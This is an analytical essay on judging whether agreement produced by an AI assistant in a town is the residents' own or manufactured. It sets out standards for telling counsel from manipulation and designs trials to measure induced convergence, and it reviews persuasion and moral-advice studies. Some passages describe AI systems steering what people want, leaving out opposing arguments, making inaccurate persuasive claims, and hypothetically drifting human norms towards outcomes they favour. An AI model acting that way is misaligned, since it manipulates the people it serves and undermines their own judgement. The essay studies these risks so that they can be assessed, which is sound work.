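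Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about desires that adapt to what is available. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. His desire changes without his awareness, and the change makes his situation easier to bear. He hasn't learned anything about grapes or deliberately trained himself to want them less, as someone might with a craving. Elster calls such preferences adaptive and thinks they lack autonomy, which is for desires roughly what good judgement is for beliefs.

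The town could easily have residents like the fox. If the council has already committed to a weight of 60, a resident may come to favour 60 because that is what she is going to get. The assistant might encourage this by often saying, truthfully, that the budget is settled. The assessor can check for this kind of change by having the council reopen the budget and then asking residents again. Someone who had only resigned herself to 60 may drift back towards 30, whereas Vera should stay at 50, since the landfill is still leaking.

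### What the system was trying to do

Under the last standard, the system may tell people things that change their minds, but it must not choose what to say in order to make them want something in particular. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well. A librarian and a salesman may hand over the same brochure, but we trust the librarian more because she doesn't mind what we decide.

He rejects it anyway, because he hopes that advanced AI will discover important and surprising things and explain them to us. He doubts that anyone can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. He wants the AI to be like a disagreeable nerd who notices where we are confused and works out how to correct us. An AI that does this is steering us, nominally only in what we believe, but what people believe affects what they want, as it did with Vera.

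A good teacher cares what her pupils conclude, and would mind if they left thinking that the sun goes round the earth. But she may be wrong about what she teaches. One commenter observes that a conspiracy theorist who sincerely wants others to understand has the same good intentions as the nerd, and that neither can tell by introspection which of the two he is.

Another commenter proposes a compromise: the AI should work to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but should not try to influence what they conclude from them. On a question of fact, understanding and conclusion may be hard to separate. If a resident has read the county survey and still says that the landfill has a lining, she probably hasn't understood the survey. But people can easily understand all twelve arguments about future generations and still answer 30 or 70, so the compromise works best on the kind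 of question the town cares about. It also settles Ines's case, because an assistant designed to help her understand the question would have told her about the other six arguments.

The aim might also show in whether the outcome depends on the listener. According to another comment, a manipulator who wants everybody to choose pink ponies will adjust what it says to each listener until they all do, so we can predict the outcome without knowing anything about the listener. With counsel, the outcome depends on what the listener is like. An assessor could check for this difference, but she can't use it alone to judge agreement. People who all receive the same good evidence about the wells will also reach the same conclusion whatever they thought before, and the commenter concedes that intelligent people should sometimes converge when they get helpful advice. An assessor who treated every shared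 conclusion as a sign of steering would be assuming that genuine convergence never happens.

The assistant's aim is also hard to identify, because the same words can serve different aims. It might have mentioned the landfill to Vera because the landfill was relevant to her soil, or because the assistant had worked out that this fact would raise her answer. To tell which, the assessor would need the assistant's instructions, the scores it was trained on and tests of what it says when the relevant facts would lower her answer. Even then, the assistant's reminders to Colin may turn out to have been a verbal habit left over from training, with no aim, and they would still have worn him down.

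### Whether there is a line to find

Byrnes considers most of these ideas and a few others, and concludes that probably no principled line separates counsel from manipulation. In his view, our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. When Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the causes back to Bob's will and stop there, as though nothing had caused it. But every desire has causes, including upbringing, hormones and whatever someone said last week. The better an observer can predict a person, the harder it is to identify the part that is really hers.

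Byrnes adds that we choose our word for influence partly by whether we like the result. We call it counsel or inspiration when we approve and manipulation when we don't. Dale Carnegie called his book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and few readers would have bought one about manipulating people into liking them. Byrnes fears that a powerful AI could deceive itself in the same way. It might sincerely want to follow human norms and avoid manipulation, but also want a particular outcome. It could then shift the norms little by little towards that outcome while thinking of each step as helpful advice.

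The most ambitious reply in the comments is that a line must exist because thinking requires one. A general problem-solver breaks a problem into smaller ones and gives each to some part of itself. A part could often do its own job better by taking over another part and using it for that job. A mind whose parts did this constantly would get nothing complicated done. So any powerful intelligence must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another, and perhaps there is one natural way that people already use without being able to describe it. The commenter calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it gives a reason to think a definition exists but doesn't supply one.

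Byrnes answers that minds don't have parts in such a literal sense. He compares planning to looking at a large painting. We look closely at one patch at a time, but the rest stays in the back of the mind and affects how we see the patch. Someone who needs a wet sweater dry in ten minutes doesn't ruin it in a hot dryer, because she keeps in mind that she wants to look nice tonight. On this view, the lesson for AI is only the obvious one, that it should keep people's wishes in mind, drop ideas that would bother them and learn from its mistakes. The commenter replies that people often lose sight of the larger goal. Byrnes agrees, but says they usually notice later and learn from it.

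Even if the commenter is right about minds, the argument may not apply to the town. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, and interference between them is bad because it defeats that goal. The residents have no such goal, since they disagree about what the town should aim for. Applied to the town, a rule that keeps the parts of a mind working together might even favour making the residents conform.

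Byrnes's scepticism is a smaller problem for the assessor than for Byrnes himself. He wants a definition precise enough to build into a machine far more capable than people, which would find any gap in it. The assessor has to judge what one assistant said to 1,000 people last year. Several commenters argue that clear cases exist and that people can judge the cases in between, as they already do with salesmen and therapists. Byrnes agrees that an AI could learn such judgements from people, but he worries that the judgements themselves can drift under the AI's influence. The assessor can reduce that risk by writing down her standard before people start using the assistant and by using judges who don't talk to it.

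### Choosing a standard that works in practice

| Standard | Vera: a true fact | Colin: repetition | Ines: good arguments from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any departure from life without the system | Not her own | Not his own | Not her own |
| The same, counting only changes in basic values | Her own | Not his own | Not her own |
| Closer to her or his view after ideal reflection | Depends on a view nobody can check | Depends on a view nobody can check | Depends on a view nobody can check |
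| Approval afterwards | Her own | His own | Her own |
| Approval beforehand | Her own | Not his own | Depends on whether she knows about the selection |
| Process: honest, open, with reasons, free to refuse | Her own | Not his own | Depends on whether openness covers omissions |
| Aim: no steering towards a conclusion | Depends on why the assistant told her | Depends on why it reminded him | Depends on why it left arguments out |

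The choice of row can greatly change how many changes of mind count as people's own. Suppose the assessor examines 200 residents who moved towards the new consensus and finds 60 cases like Vera's, 80 like Colin's and 60 like Ines's. If she disqualifies any change that departs from what would have happened without the system, none of the 200 count. If she instead accepts any change that the person approves of afterwards, and everyone approves, all 200 count.

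No single row is enough, but some work well together. The assessor can begin with the question that holds the facts fixed. Residents whose answer to it hasn't changed have only changed their beliefs about the facts, and for them she needs to check little more than whether the facts were true and whether the assistant left out others that mattered. For everyone else, she can check the conversations for honesty, openness, reasons and the freedom to refuse. She can then describe the process, including what the assistant left out, to residents who haven't been through it and ask whether they would accept its result for themselves. Finally, she can show the same description to the people concerned and let any of them disown the change.

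The assessor should check for one-sidedness across the whole town, because an assistant that gives one side in a single conversation may only be answering the question it got. If it gave 900 residents the case for the future and 30 the case against, she has found a pattern that no resident could have seen. Evidence about the assistant's aim can add to her suspicion, but a process that fails the other checks shouldn't pass just because the aim was harmless.

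Reasonable assessors will disagree about the remaining group, people like Ines, so the assessor can report two figures. People's own changes make up 60 of the 200 (30%) without counting those of Ines's group, or 120 (60%) counting them. If the council is about to do something it can't easily undo, it should rely on the 30% figure.

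## Measuring how much of the agreement the system caused

To measure how much of the agreement the assistant caused, an assessor has to compare residents who had it with similar residents who didn't. Even if she read every conversation the town had with the assistant, she wouldn't know how many residents' views would have grown closer without it. The comparison works best if she starts before anyone has used the assistant, so suppose the council had hired her one month before launch.

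Before collecting data, the researcher writes down which questions she will ask and how she will measure convergence. If she tried enough measures, one would probably show a large effect by chance.

### Recording views and checking that they mean something

Every resident answers both the 0-to-100 question and the version that fixes the facts about the landfill before meeting the assistant, because the assessor can't reconstruct those answers later.

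A resident who has never thought about future generations will still give a number, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers rarely check for this. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings of its replies.) They distinguish four kinds of answer:

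- A *non-attitude* has no opinion behind it.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it changes with the wording.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from the survey itself, as when someone misreads the task.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and under rewording, and fits the person's other views and choices.

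The assessor can test for non-attitudes and constructed preferences by asking again. If a resident's answer changes a lot when she hears the same question two weeks later, it was probably a non-attitude. The assessor can detect constructed preferences by rewording the question. Someone who gives future generations 60 out of 100 should give people now alive 40, and if her two answers are far from adding up to 100, the wording is influencing them. The assessor can also change the order of the questions, and ask about related matters, such as who should pay to line the landfill, to see whether a resident's answers are consistent.

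Ghafouri and colleagues ran checks of this kind on two existing collections of ratings. In one, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a friendly greeting, and the same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent. They also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 25 of them to non-attitudes, but 44 ratings are too small a sample to show how common each kind of inconsistency is elsewhere.

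Careless ratings pulled the harm scores down rather than cancelling out. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. (The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of leaving people out, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that.) Age, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the assessor can't use these traits to screen for it and has to ask people the same questions twice.

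Answers that become more stable can also look like convergence. Suppose residents answer the same question twice, two weeks apart, and the differences between their two answers have a standard deviation of 14 points. (All figures for the town are invented.) Then about 100 of the starting variance of 400 is noise (variance is the standard deviation squared). If a year with the assistant only makes residents surer of what they already thought, that noise disappears and the standard deviation falls from 20 to about 17, even though nobody's view has moved closer to anyone else's. To detect this, the assessor has to ask the question twice at the end of the trial as well as at the start.

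Repeating questions doesn't help when people understand them differently but answer consistently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what 1,500 people wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of them. But some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A survey that asked only whether AI should be truthful would have found agreement and missed these differences in meaning. The assessor should therefore interview a few dozen residents about which future people they had in mind when they answered.

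### Choosing by lot who goes without

The assessor then draws lots to decide which residents will go without the assistant for the year. The 60 residents who chose to avoid it made a poor holdout group because whatever made them avoid it may also have shaped their views. A lottery makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to ask about.

The best time to do this is before a public launch. The Washington Post did so with an AI search feature in the autumn of 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes 37,561 readers, of whom 10,922 saw an AI answer above their search results and the rest saw ordinary results from the same articles. The groups weren't perfectly matched. The share of readers who got the AI answer varied from day to day, and small differences between the groups before their first search were statistically significant when tested together.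 Adjusting for those differences and for the week of each reader's first search barely changed the estimates. The town's assessor should run the same check on her groups' starting answers.

People in the holdout group may also change simply because someone keeps asking them about future generations. They should therefore answer every survey that the users answer, and ideally do something similar to using the assistant. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The policy group's opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations. That change was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore have overstated the evidence that discussing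 policy with the chatbots spread opinions out.

After assigning residents to groups by lot, the assessor analyzes everyone in their assigned group, including those who hardly use the assistant. If she moved the light users to the holdout group, residents would again be choosing their own group.

### Two systems with different starting values

The assessor also splits the users at random between two systems. The builders train system A to lean towards the present and system B to lean towards the future. If the residents' own reflection is at work, both sets of users should end up in about the same place. If the systems are doing the work, each set should end up nearer to where its system started. (Residents should know that they may get an assistant with a slant, and agree to it, which may make them somewhat harder to influence than they would otherwise be.)

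In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used a similar design without AI. They divided Democrats and Republicans at random among ten separate "worlds" and asked for their views on 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The first ten people's answers predicted later answers in the same world fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), while opinion in the worlds without influence predicted them poorly (0.18). The assessor can make the same comparison by checking whether users' final views are closer to the holdout group's views or to their system's starting point. Macy and colleagues picked issues on which few people had opinions yet,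 so residents with settled views should be harder to sway.

Their worlds all ran under the same rules and still ended up in different places. So if A's users finish at 42 and B's at 61, part of the gap could come from who happened to talk to each system early on. To account for this, the assessor can run three separate copies of each system, each with its own 100 residents. If the starting values made no difference, all three copies of A would finish below all three copies of B one time in 20.

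The assessor must assign residents to A or B at random, because if residents chose, a gap between the systems could come from differences between their users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates people who pick the AI model they prefer, with each model then learning from its own audience. The simulation tests whether sorting causes the gap by shuffling the feedback among users before the models learn from it, which keeps the choices and the amount of feedback the same but breaks the link between a model and its audience. Random assignment makes the shuffle unnecessary, but the assessor can also test the effect of learning by freezing an extra copy of A so that it learns nothing during the year. If the frozen copy's users converge less than the other copies' users, learning from the people it advises is adding to A's influence.

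### Taking the systems away and testing their arguments

At the end of the year, the assessor surveys everyone, switches both systems off, and repeats the survey three months later. If people return to their earlier views, the systems were sustaining the new ones, as the assistant that reported averages would do with stubborn residents. If people keep their new views, the assessor still doesn't know why. Vera might stay at 50 for a good reason and Colin out of habit.

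Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, give a small example of the method. Sixty-one students did creative tasks unaided on day 1. About half of them had ChatGPT for the next five days, and then everyone worked unaided again on days 7 and 30. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity largely disappeared, but its members' ideas were still more alike than the other group's a month later. If Liu and colleagues had measured only performance, they might have concluded that nothing had lasted.

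Switching a system off can't replace a holdout group. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Moving people onto the algorithm shifted some of their political opinions, but moving people off it had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow certain accounts, which they kept following after the switch. A company that tested only switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political influence.

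In the last step, the assessor tests the systems' arguments without the systems, waiting until after the withdrawal because this test uses up the holdout group. She prints the arguments that system B gave most often as a leaflet from the county library. A third of the holdout group reads the leaflet, a third reads the same leaflet with the opposing case added, and a third reads nothing. If the leaflet moves people about as far as B did, the arguments explain B's effect. If it moves them only when the opposing case is missing, the effect comes from B leaving that case out. Holdout members suit this test better than Ines, who would see the missing arguments only after she had made up her mind.

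The deliberative poll, which political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is a more thorough version of the balanced leaflet. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues compared the effect of their chatbots with the results of four such polls on the same 65 proposals. They admit that somebody still has to decide what goes into the briefing papers, so the comparison is fairer but still not neutral.

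### A worked trial

Suppose the assessor puts 400 residents in the holdout group and gives each system 300. After a year, she finds the following.

| Group | Start: mean and standard deviation | After a year: mean and standard deviation | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 50 and 20 | 52 and 18 | 400 − 324 = 76 |
| System A's users | 50 and 20 | 42 and 10 | 400 − 100 = 300 |
| System B's users | 50 and 20 | 61 and 10 | 400 − 100 = 300 |

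The holdout group's answers came a little closer together without any assistant, perhaps because of a flood or an argument in the local paper. A's users presumably lived through the same events. If they would otherwise have changed as the holdout group did, system A caused the rest of the fall in their variance, which is

(300 − 76) / 300 = 224/300,

or about three quarters. The same goes for B.

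The system's share depends on how she measures spread. In standard deviations, the spread of the users' answers fell by 10 and the holdout group's by 2, which would make the system's share 80%. The luck of the draw affects the share more than the choice of measure does. With 400 people in the holdout group, another lottery could easily have given that group a variance between about 280 and 370, which would put the system's share between 60% and 90%. Even this range is calculated as if residents were independent, although A's users all talked to one system (or to a few copies of it).

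She can tell from the means where the agreement came from. A's users finished 10 points lower than the holdout group, and B's users finished 9 points higher. Whichever system the council had bought, it would have heard of an equally strong consensus, but the consensus would have been at 42 with A and 61 with B. Since where users ended up depended on which system they used, most of this convergence is induced.

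The assessor can also estimate the target towards which each system drew its users, if she assumes that it moved them all the same fraction of the way. The standard deviation of 10, against 18 in the holdout group, then means that users moved about 44% of the way. To bring the mean from 52 to 42, A's target must have been about 30, and to bring it from 52 to 61, B's must have been about 72. She can then ask each system how much weight the future should get. If the answers are about 30 and about 72, she has further evidence that residents were moving towards their system's answer.

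Pooling all 600 users would have hidden most of this. Their combined mean is 51.5, almost the same as the holdout group's 52, so the assistants would have seemed not to have moved anyone.

Suppose that three months after the switch-off, the holdout group is still at 52 and 18, while A's users have drifted back to 47 and 15. The variance among A's users is now 225, so 99 of the 224 points that the system removed are still missing. A little over half of A's effect depended on people continuing to use it. Forgetting can look the same as release from pressure, so the part that faded was not necessarily the illegitimate part.

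Finally, suppose B's arguments in leaflet form raise readers' answers by 6 points, and the leaflet with both sides raises them by 1. B itself had raised its users' answers by 9. About 5 of those 9 points seem to come from hearing only one side. Another 3 may come from the repetition, the personal tailoring or the trust built up over a year. Those 3 may also arise because a leaflet takes only ten minutes to read, so a fairer test would have a person or another assistant make the same arguments over several months.

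### When both systems end in the same place

Suppose instead that both sets of users finish at 58 with a standard deviation of 10, while the holdout group again finishes at 52 with a standard deviation of 18. The systems still caused about three quarters of the fall in variance. But the different starting values no longer explain where people ended up, so something the two systems have in common must have drawn users to 58.

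That could be a good reason. If both systems told people that seepage from the landfill will reach the wells, residents may have raised their answers whatever else they heard. It could also be a shared bias, perhaps because the builders trained both systems on much the same text and changed only the final instructions. Buying from two companies doesn't rule this out. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested, all from different companies, had strikingly similar effects on people's views, and the researchers cite earlier work in which political biases were highly correlated across models.

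If leaflet readers who get both sides also move to about 58, this strengthens the case for a good reason. The assessor can also test the systems without involving residents, by giving each one a made-up county survey that finds the landfill safely lined. A system that was passing on a good reason should now argue for a lower figure. One that argues for 58 whatever the survey finds is no better evidence than Colin's reminders.

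Neither version of the trial shows whether the influence was legitimate, and both count Vera and Colin the same way. A deliberative poll would also show up as a cause of convergence. Participants' answers did come somewhat closer together in the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, and few people would call that manipulation. To judge whether the influence was legitimate, the assessor has to check what the users heard against the standard she chose in advance.

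She also can't multiply the two results. Suppose the systems caused three quarters of the convergence, and 30% of the changed minds she examined pass her standard. That doesn't mean 30% of the convergence the systems caused is legitimate, because a few people who move a long way can reduce the variance more than many who move a little.

### What can go wrong during the trial

*Users talk to the holdout group.* Residents who go without the assistant still have neighbours who use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which 60% of people adopt an AI tool with a slant, and the average opinion of the whole network shifts in the tool's direction. In the town, this effect would make the systems' influence look smaller than it is. If the holdout group's standard deviation would have stayed at 20 without its conversations with users, the systems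 caused the whole fall of 300 in variance, and it was wrong to attribute a quarter of it to the town.

To detect this, the assessor can use a randomised saturation design, which Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) analyse in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*. She randomly assigns neighbourhoods to have either 25% or 75% users, then randomly chooses the users within each. If talk between residents makes no difference, those without the assistant should look the same in both kinds of neighbourhood. If the standard deviation among them is 19 where users are few and 16 where users are many, the influence is spreading. Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, develop statistical tests for this, including one for whether the spillover on every person stays below a limit chosen in advance.

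Measuring the spillover doesn't remove it. If the council mainly wants an accurate figure for the systems' total effect, *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends giving everyone in a cluster the same treatment. This might mean comparing towns that have the assistant with towns that don't. The estimate would be less precise, because ten towns provide only ten random assignments, however many people live in them.

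*Dissenters drop out.* Suppose the 30 of A's 300 users who started highest, with an average of 85, keep their views but stop answering surveys. The other 270 have a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 10, so the result looks the same. If the missing 30 were included, the standard deviation would be about 16, and the system would have removed about 60 points of variance instead of 224.

The assessor can detect selective dropout by comparing how many people leave each group and how those people answered at the start. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had to change their feed were slightly more likely to drop out than the others (22.7% against 20.9%), and checked that this didn't explain their results. Even when dropout rates are equal, the comparison can be biased if the holdout group loses people who have moved house and A's group loses people who disagree with A. The best remedy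 is to randomly select some of the people who left and pay them enough to answer. Otherwise, the assessor can recalculate the result as if everyone who left had kept their starting answer, and report both figures.

*Averages hide clusters.* If half of A's users finish at exactly 32 and the other half at exactly 52, their mean is 42 and their standard deviation is 10. These figures match the table, but the users are now in two groups 20 points apart with nobody in between. The assessor should plot all the answers. She should also compare groups that she named in advance, as Hewitt and colleagues did when they looked at how each party's supporters responded. Similarly, Macy and colleagues averaged the size of the gap between the parties and ignored its direction, because divisions in opposite directions would have cancelled out when averaged over all worlds.

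*The systems learn from each other's users.* Many companies retrain all their systems on one pool of data. If A learns from conversations with B's users, it will pick up some of B's influence, and the two sets of users will finish closer together than if each system had learned only from its own. The assessor might then mistake a result like 42 and 61 for one like 58 and 58. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this symbiosis bias and reports signs of it in a trial of a large recommender system, where one version promoted recent content in some countries. In the other countries, people engaged more with recent content if their country's tastes had already overlapped more with those of the countries where it was promoted.

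Brennan and colleagues argue that a trial should keep the loop between a system and its own users, which is part of what the trial measures, and cut the loop between one system and another. The simplest way to cut it is to let each system learn only from its own users. But a system with less data may perform worse, and the two systems will be affected unequally unless their groups are the same size. Switching everyone between A and B each month would also keep the systems apart at any one time, but A's effects would carry over into B's months, which would spoil the result of a trial about lasting changes of mind. None of these designs helps with text that both systems learned from before the trial began.

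### When nobody is left to hold out

Most councils will ask for an assessment only after everyone has used the assistant for years. By then, the assessor can't assign a holdout group, but she may find a comparison that arose for other reasons.

A staggered release gives the most useful comparison. Suppose the valley gets the assistant in January and the hill gets it in April. By the end of March, the standard deviation has fallen from 20 to 15 in the valley and from 21 to 20 on the hill. The assistant's estimated effect is the valley's fall of 5 minus the hill's fall of 1, or 4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the two places to start at different levels. It assumes that they would have changed at the same rate without the assistant, and the assessor can check whether they did so in earlier years.

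In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this method on Change.org, which offered an AI writing tool to people in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before people in Australia. Trends in the countries had been parallel beforehand. Petitions became more alike once the tool was available. They couldn't reliably see who had used the tool, so they measured the effect of having access, which is smaller than the effect of use if many people ignore the tool. They estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access were AI-generated. They also looked separately at people who had written petitions both before and after the tool arrived, to check that changes in style didn't just come from different writers. The similarity analysis wasn't in the plan they registered in advance, so it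 deserves a little more caution than the rest.

Bans and outages let the assessor measure what changes when people lose access to a system. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy during those weeks with developers in France or Portugal. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also studies programmers during the ban, and repeats the calculation for April 2022, when there was no ban and the method should find no effect. The assessor could use an outage of the town's assistant in the same way. But people's opinions may not move back when a system is switched off, as the trial on X suggests. If opinions don't change during a four-week outage, she has learned little about how much the assistant influenced them in the years before.

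If every place got the system at the same time, the assessor can try to construct a comparison. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tests whether people now use ChatGPT's favourite words more often when they talk. For each such word, the researchers combine other words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, and that followed a similar pattern before its release, to estimate how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT. Their main assumption is that ChatGPT hasn't changed how people use those other words, and the method fails if it has. For the town, the assessor could compare residents' answers about future generations with their answers on subjects the assistant rarely discusses, such as school uniforms. She would first need years of surveys in which opinions on both had moved together.

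Archived surveys can supply a baseline when nobody recorded one at the time. If the county asked the same question ten years ago, the assessor knows what residents thought before the assistant arrived, but not what they would think now without it, because ten years of floods, elections and newcomers have also changed opinion. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on subjects such as immigration because too much had changed in the few years since the last deliberative poll, and they expect to need new polls soon for many of the questions they kept. An archive is therefore most useful when the survey dates from shortly before the release, uses the same wording, and covers at least one place where the system arrived later.

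## What studies of people and AI systems have found

For an assistant to make the residents of a real town converge and then learn from the result, three things have to happen. It has to influence individual residents. That influence has to make them more alike, which doesn't follow automatically. It also has to learn from the residents it has changed and pass on what it learned. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and there is less evidence for each step than for the one before it.

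### How far one conversation moves a person

The best evidence concerns influence on individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

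The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control chat, but the AI systems raised it by about 12.9 points.

A rise of 12.9 points in 15 minutes is more than the town's mean rose in a year. But if every resident rose by 12.9 points, the standard deviation would still be 20. People become more alike only if those furthest from the AI's position move the most. There is some sign that they do, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the lower quartile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the upper quartile. Hackenburg and colleagues note, however, that people who already agreed had less room to move. In an invented example, a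 resident at 30 who rose by 15 points and one at 70 who rose by 5 would end up 30 points apart instead of 40.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more than the debaters. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also couldn't tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had made things up. Someone in a 14-minute chat has little chance to check a claim the way Vera did when she looked up the county survey before changing her answer.

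An assistant may not need to know people well to persuade them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence increased the effect more, from 8.3 points with a plain instruction to persuade to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

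In both sets of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade. The results therefore show how persuasive a system can be when instructed to persuade. An assistant that mentions future generations in passing while helping with tax forms may influence people much less.

### Advice on right and wrong

A chatbot can change someone's view of a policy by changing their beliefs about its effects. The town's question also depends on how people weigh one group's interests against another's, which several recent trials come closer to testing.

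Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from the same language model. One reasoned from moral rules and the other from whatever outcome is best overall. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. A harmful act leads to the better outcome in half of the dilemmas but not the others, so each person's answers give separate scores for how much they care about rules and about outcomes.

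The two groups had started out alike, but after the discussions each was closer to the principles of the chatbot it had talked to. Users of the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than users of the other chatbot, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on outcomes. This is a small version of the town's comparison between systems with different starting values.

The second study added a control group, whose members judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, and asked all 274 participants about 11 policies, including compulsory vaccination and assisted dying. The rule-based chatbot raised the rules score by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the outcome-based one raised the outcomes score by 0.67. Lyu and colleagues then estimated how much these shifts affected participants' views of the policies, which the chatbots had never discussed.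 A higher rules score was associated with less support for 10 of the 11 policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The higher outcomes score had no significant effect on views of any policy.

Lyu and colleagues had predicted that null result, because people who agree that outcomes are what count can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be. The result matters for the council because residents could likewise come to share a principle about future generations without agreeing on a budget. The positive result is less secure than it looks. It comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the rules score. Nobody assigned people their scores at random, so anything else that makes people both stricter about rules and warier of new policies could inflate the estimate.

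Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, set up an experiment even closer to manufactured agreement, although they were not studying convergence. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to push each rating towards the middle of the scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. A second chatbot talked about the other four acts without bringing up morality.

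Among the 26 people who had ratings on both sides of the middle, the low ratings averaged 3.2 and the high ratings 7.5 before the conversations. The averages were 4.4 and 7.1 immediately afterwards, and 4.7 and 7.0 two weeks later, so the gap shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. If two residents had disagreed about the same act, their ratings would presumably have moved closer too, and each would have believed that she had changed hers just by thinking it over.

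Some of this change may have happened without any persuasion, because people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, and people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one. The average rating for the acts in the control condition stayed flat, but these opposite changes could have cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was small at first, and overall it had disappeared two weeks later.

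People's agreement with an adviser is more plausibly their own if good reasons changed their minds. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones but followed both equally. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than the same kind of advice without reasons, though absurd reasons may have put people off. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries also trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice.

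This seems to conflict with the finding that factual claims are what persuade people, but both findings may be right. You can think of reasons for or against giving your partner the last slice of pizza, but you can't think up statistics about immigration. The town's question has a factual part and an ethical part, so the assistant could have supplied facts about the wells while residents simply deferred to it on the ethics. Landes and colleagues' result is worrying for the ethical part, because residents who would have changed their views just as much without any reasons are more like Colin than like Vera.

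### What is left weeks or months later

| Study and measure | Time until researchers asked again | How much of the first effect was left |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient moral ratings | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Lyu and colleagues, gap in outcomes score between the two groups | 2 weeks | About 74% |
| Lyu and colleagues, gap in rules score between the two groups | 2 weeks | About 59% |
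| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 experiments, political views | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 experiments, political views | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
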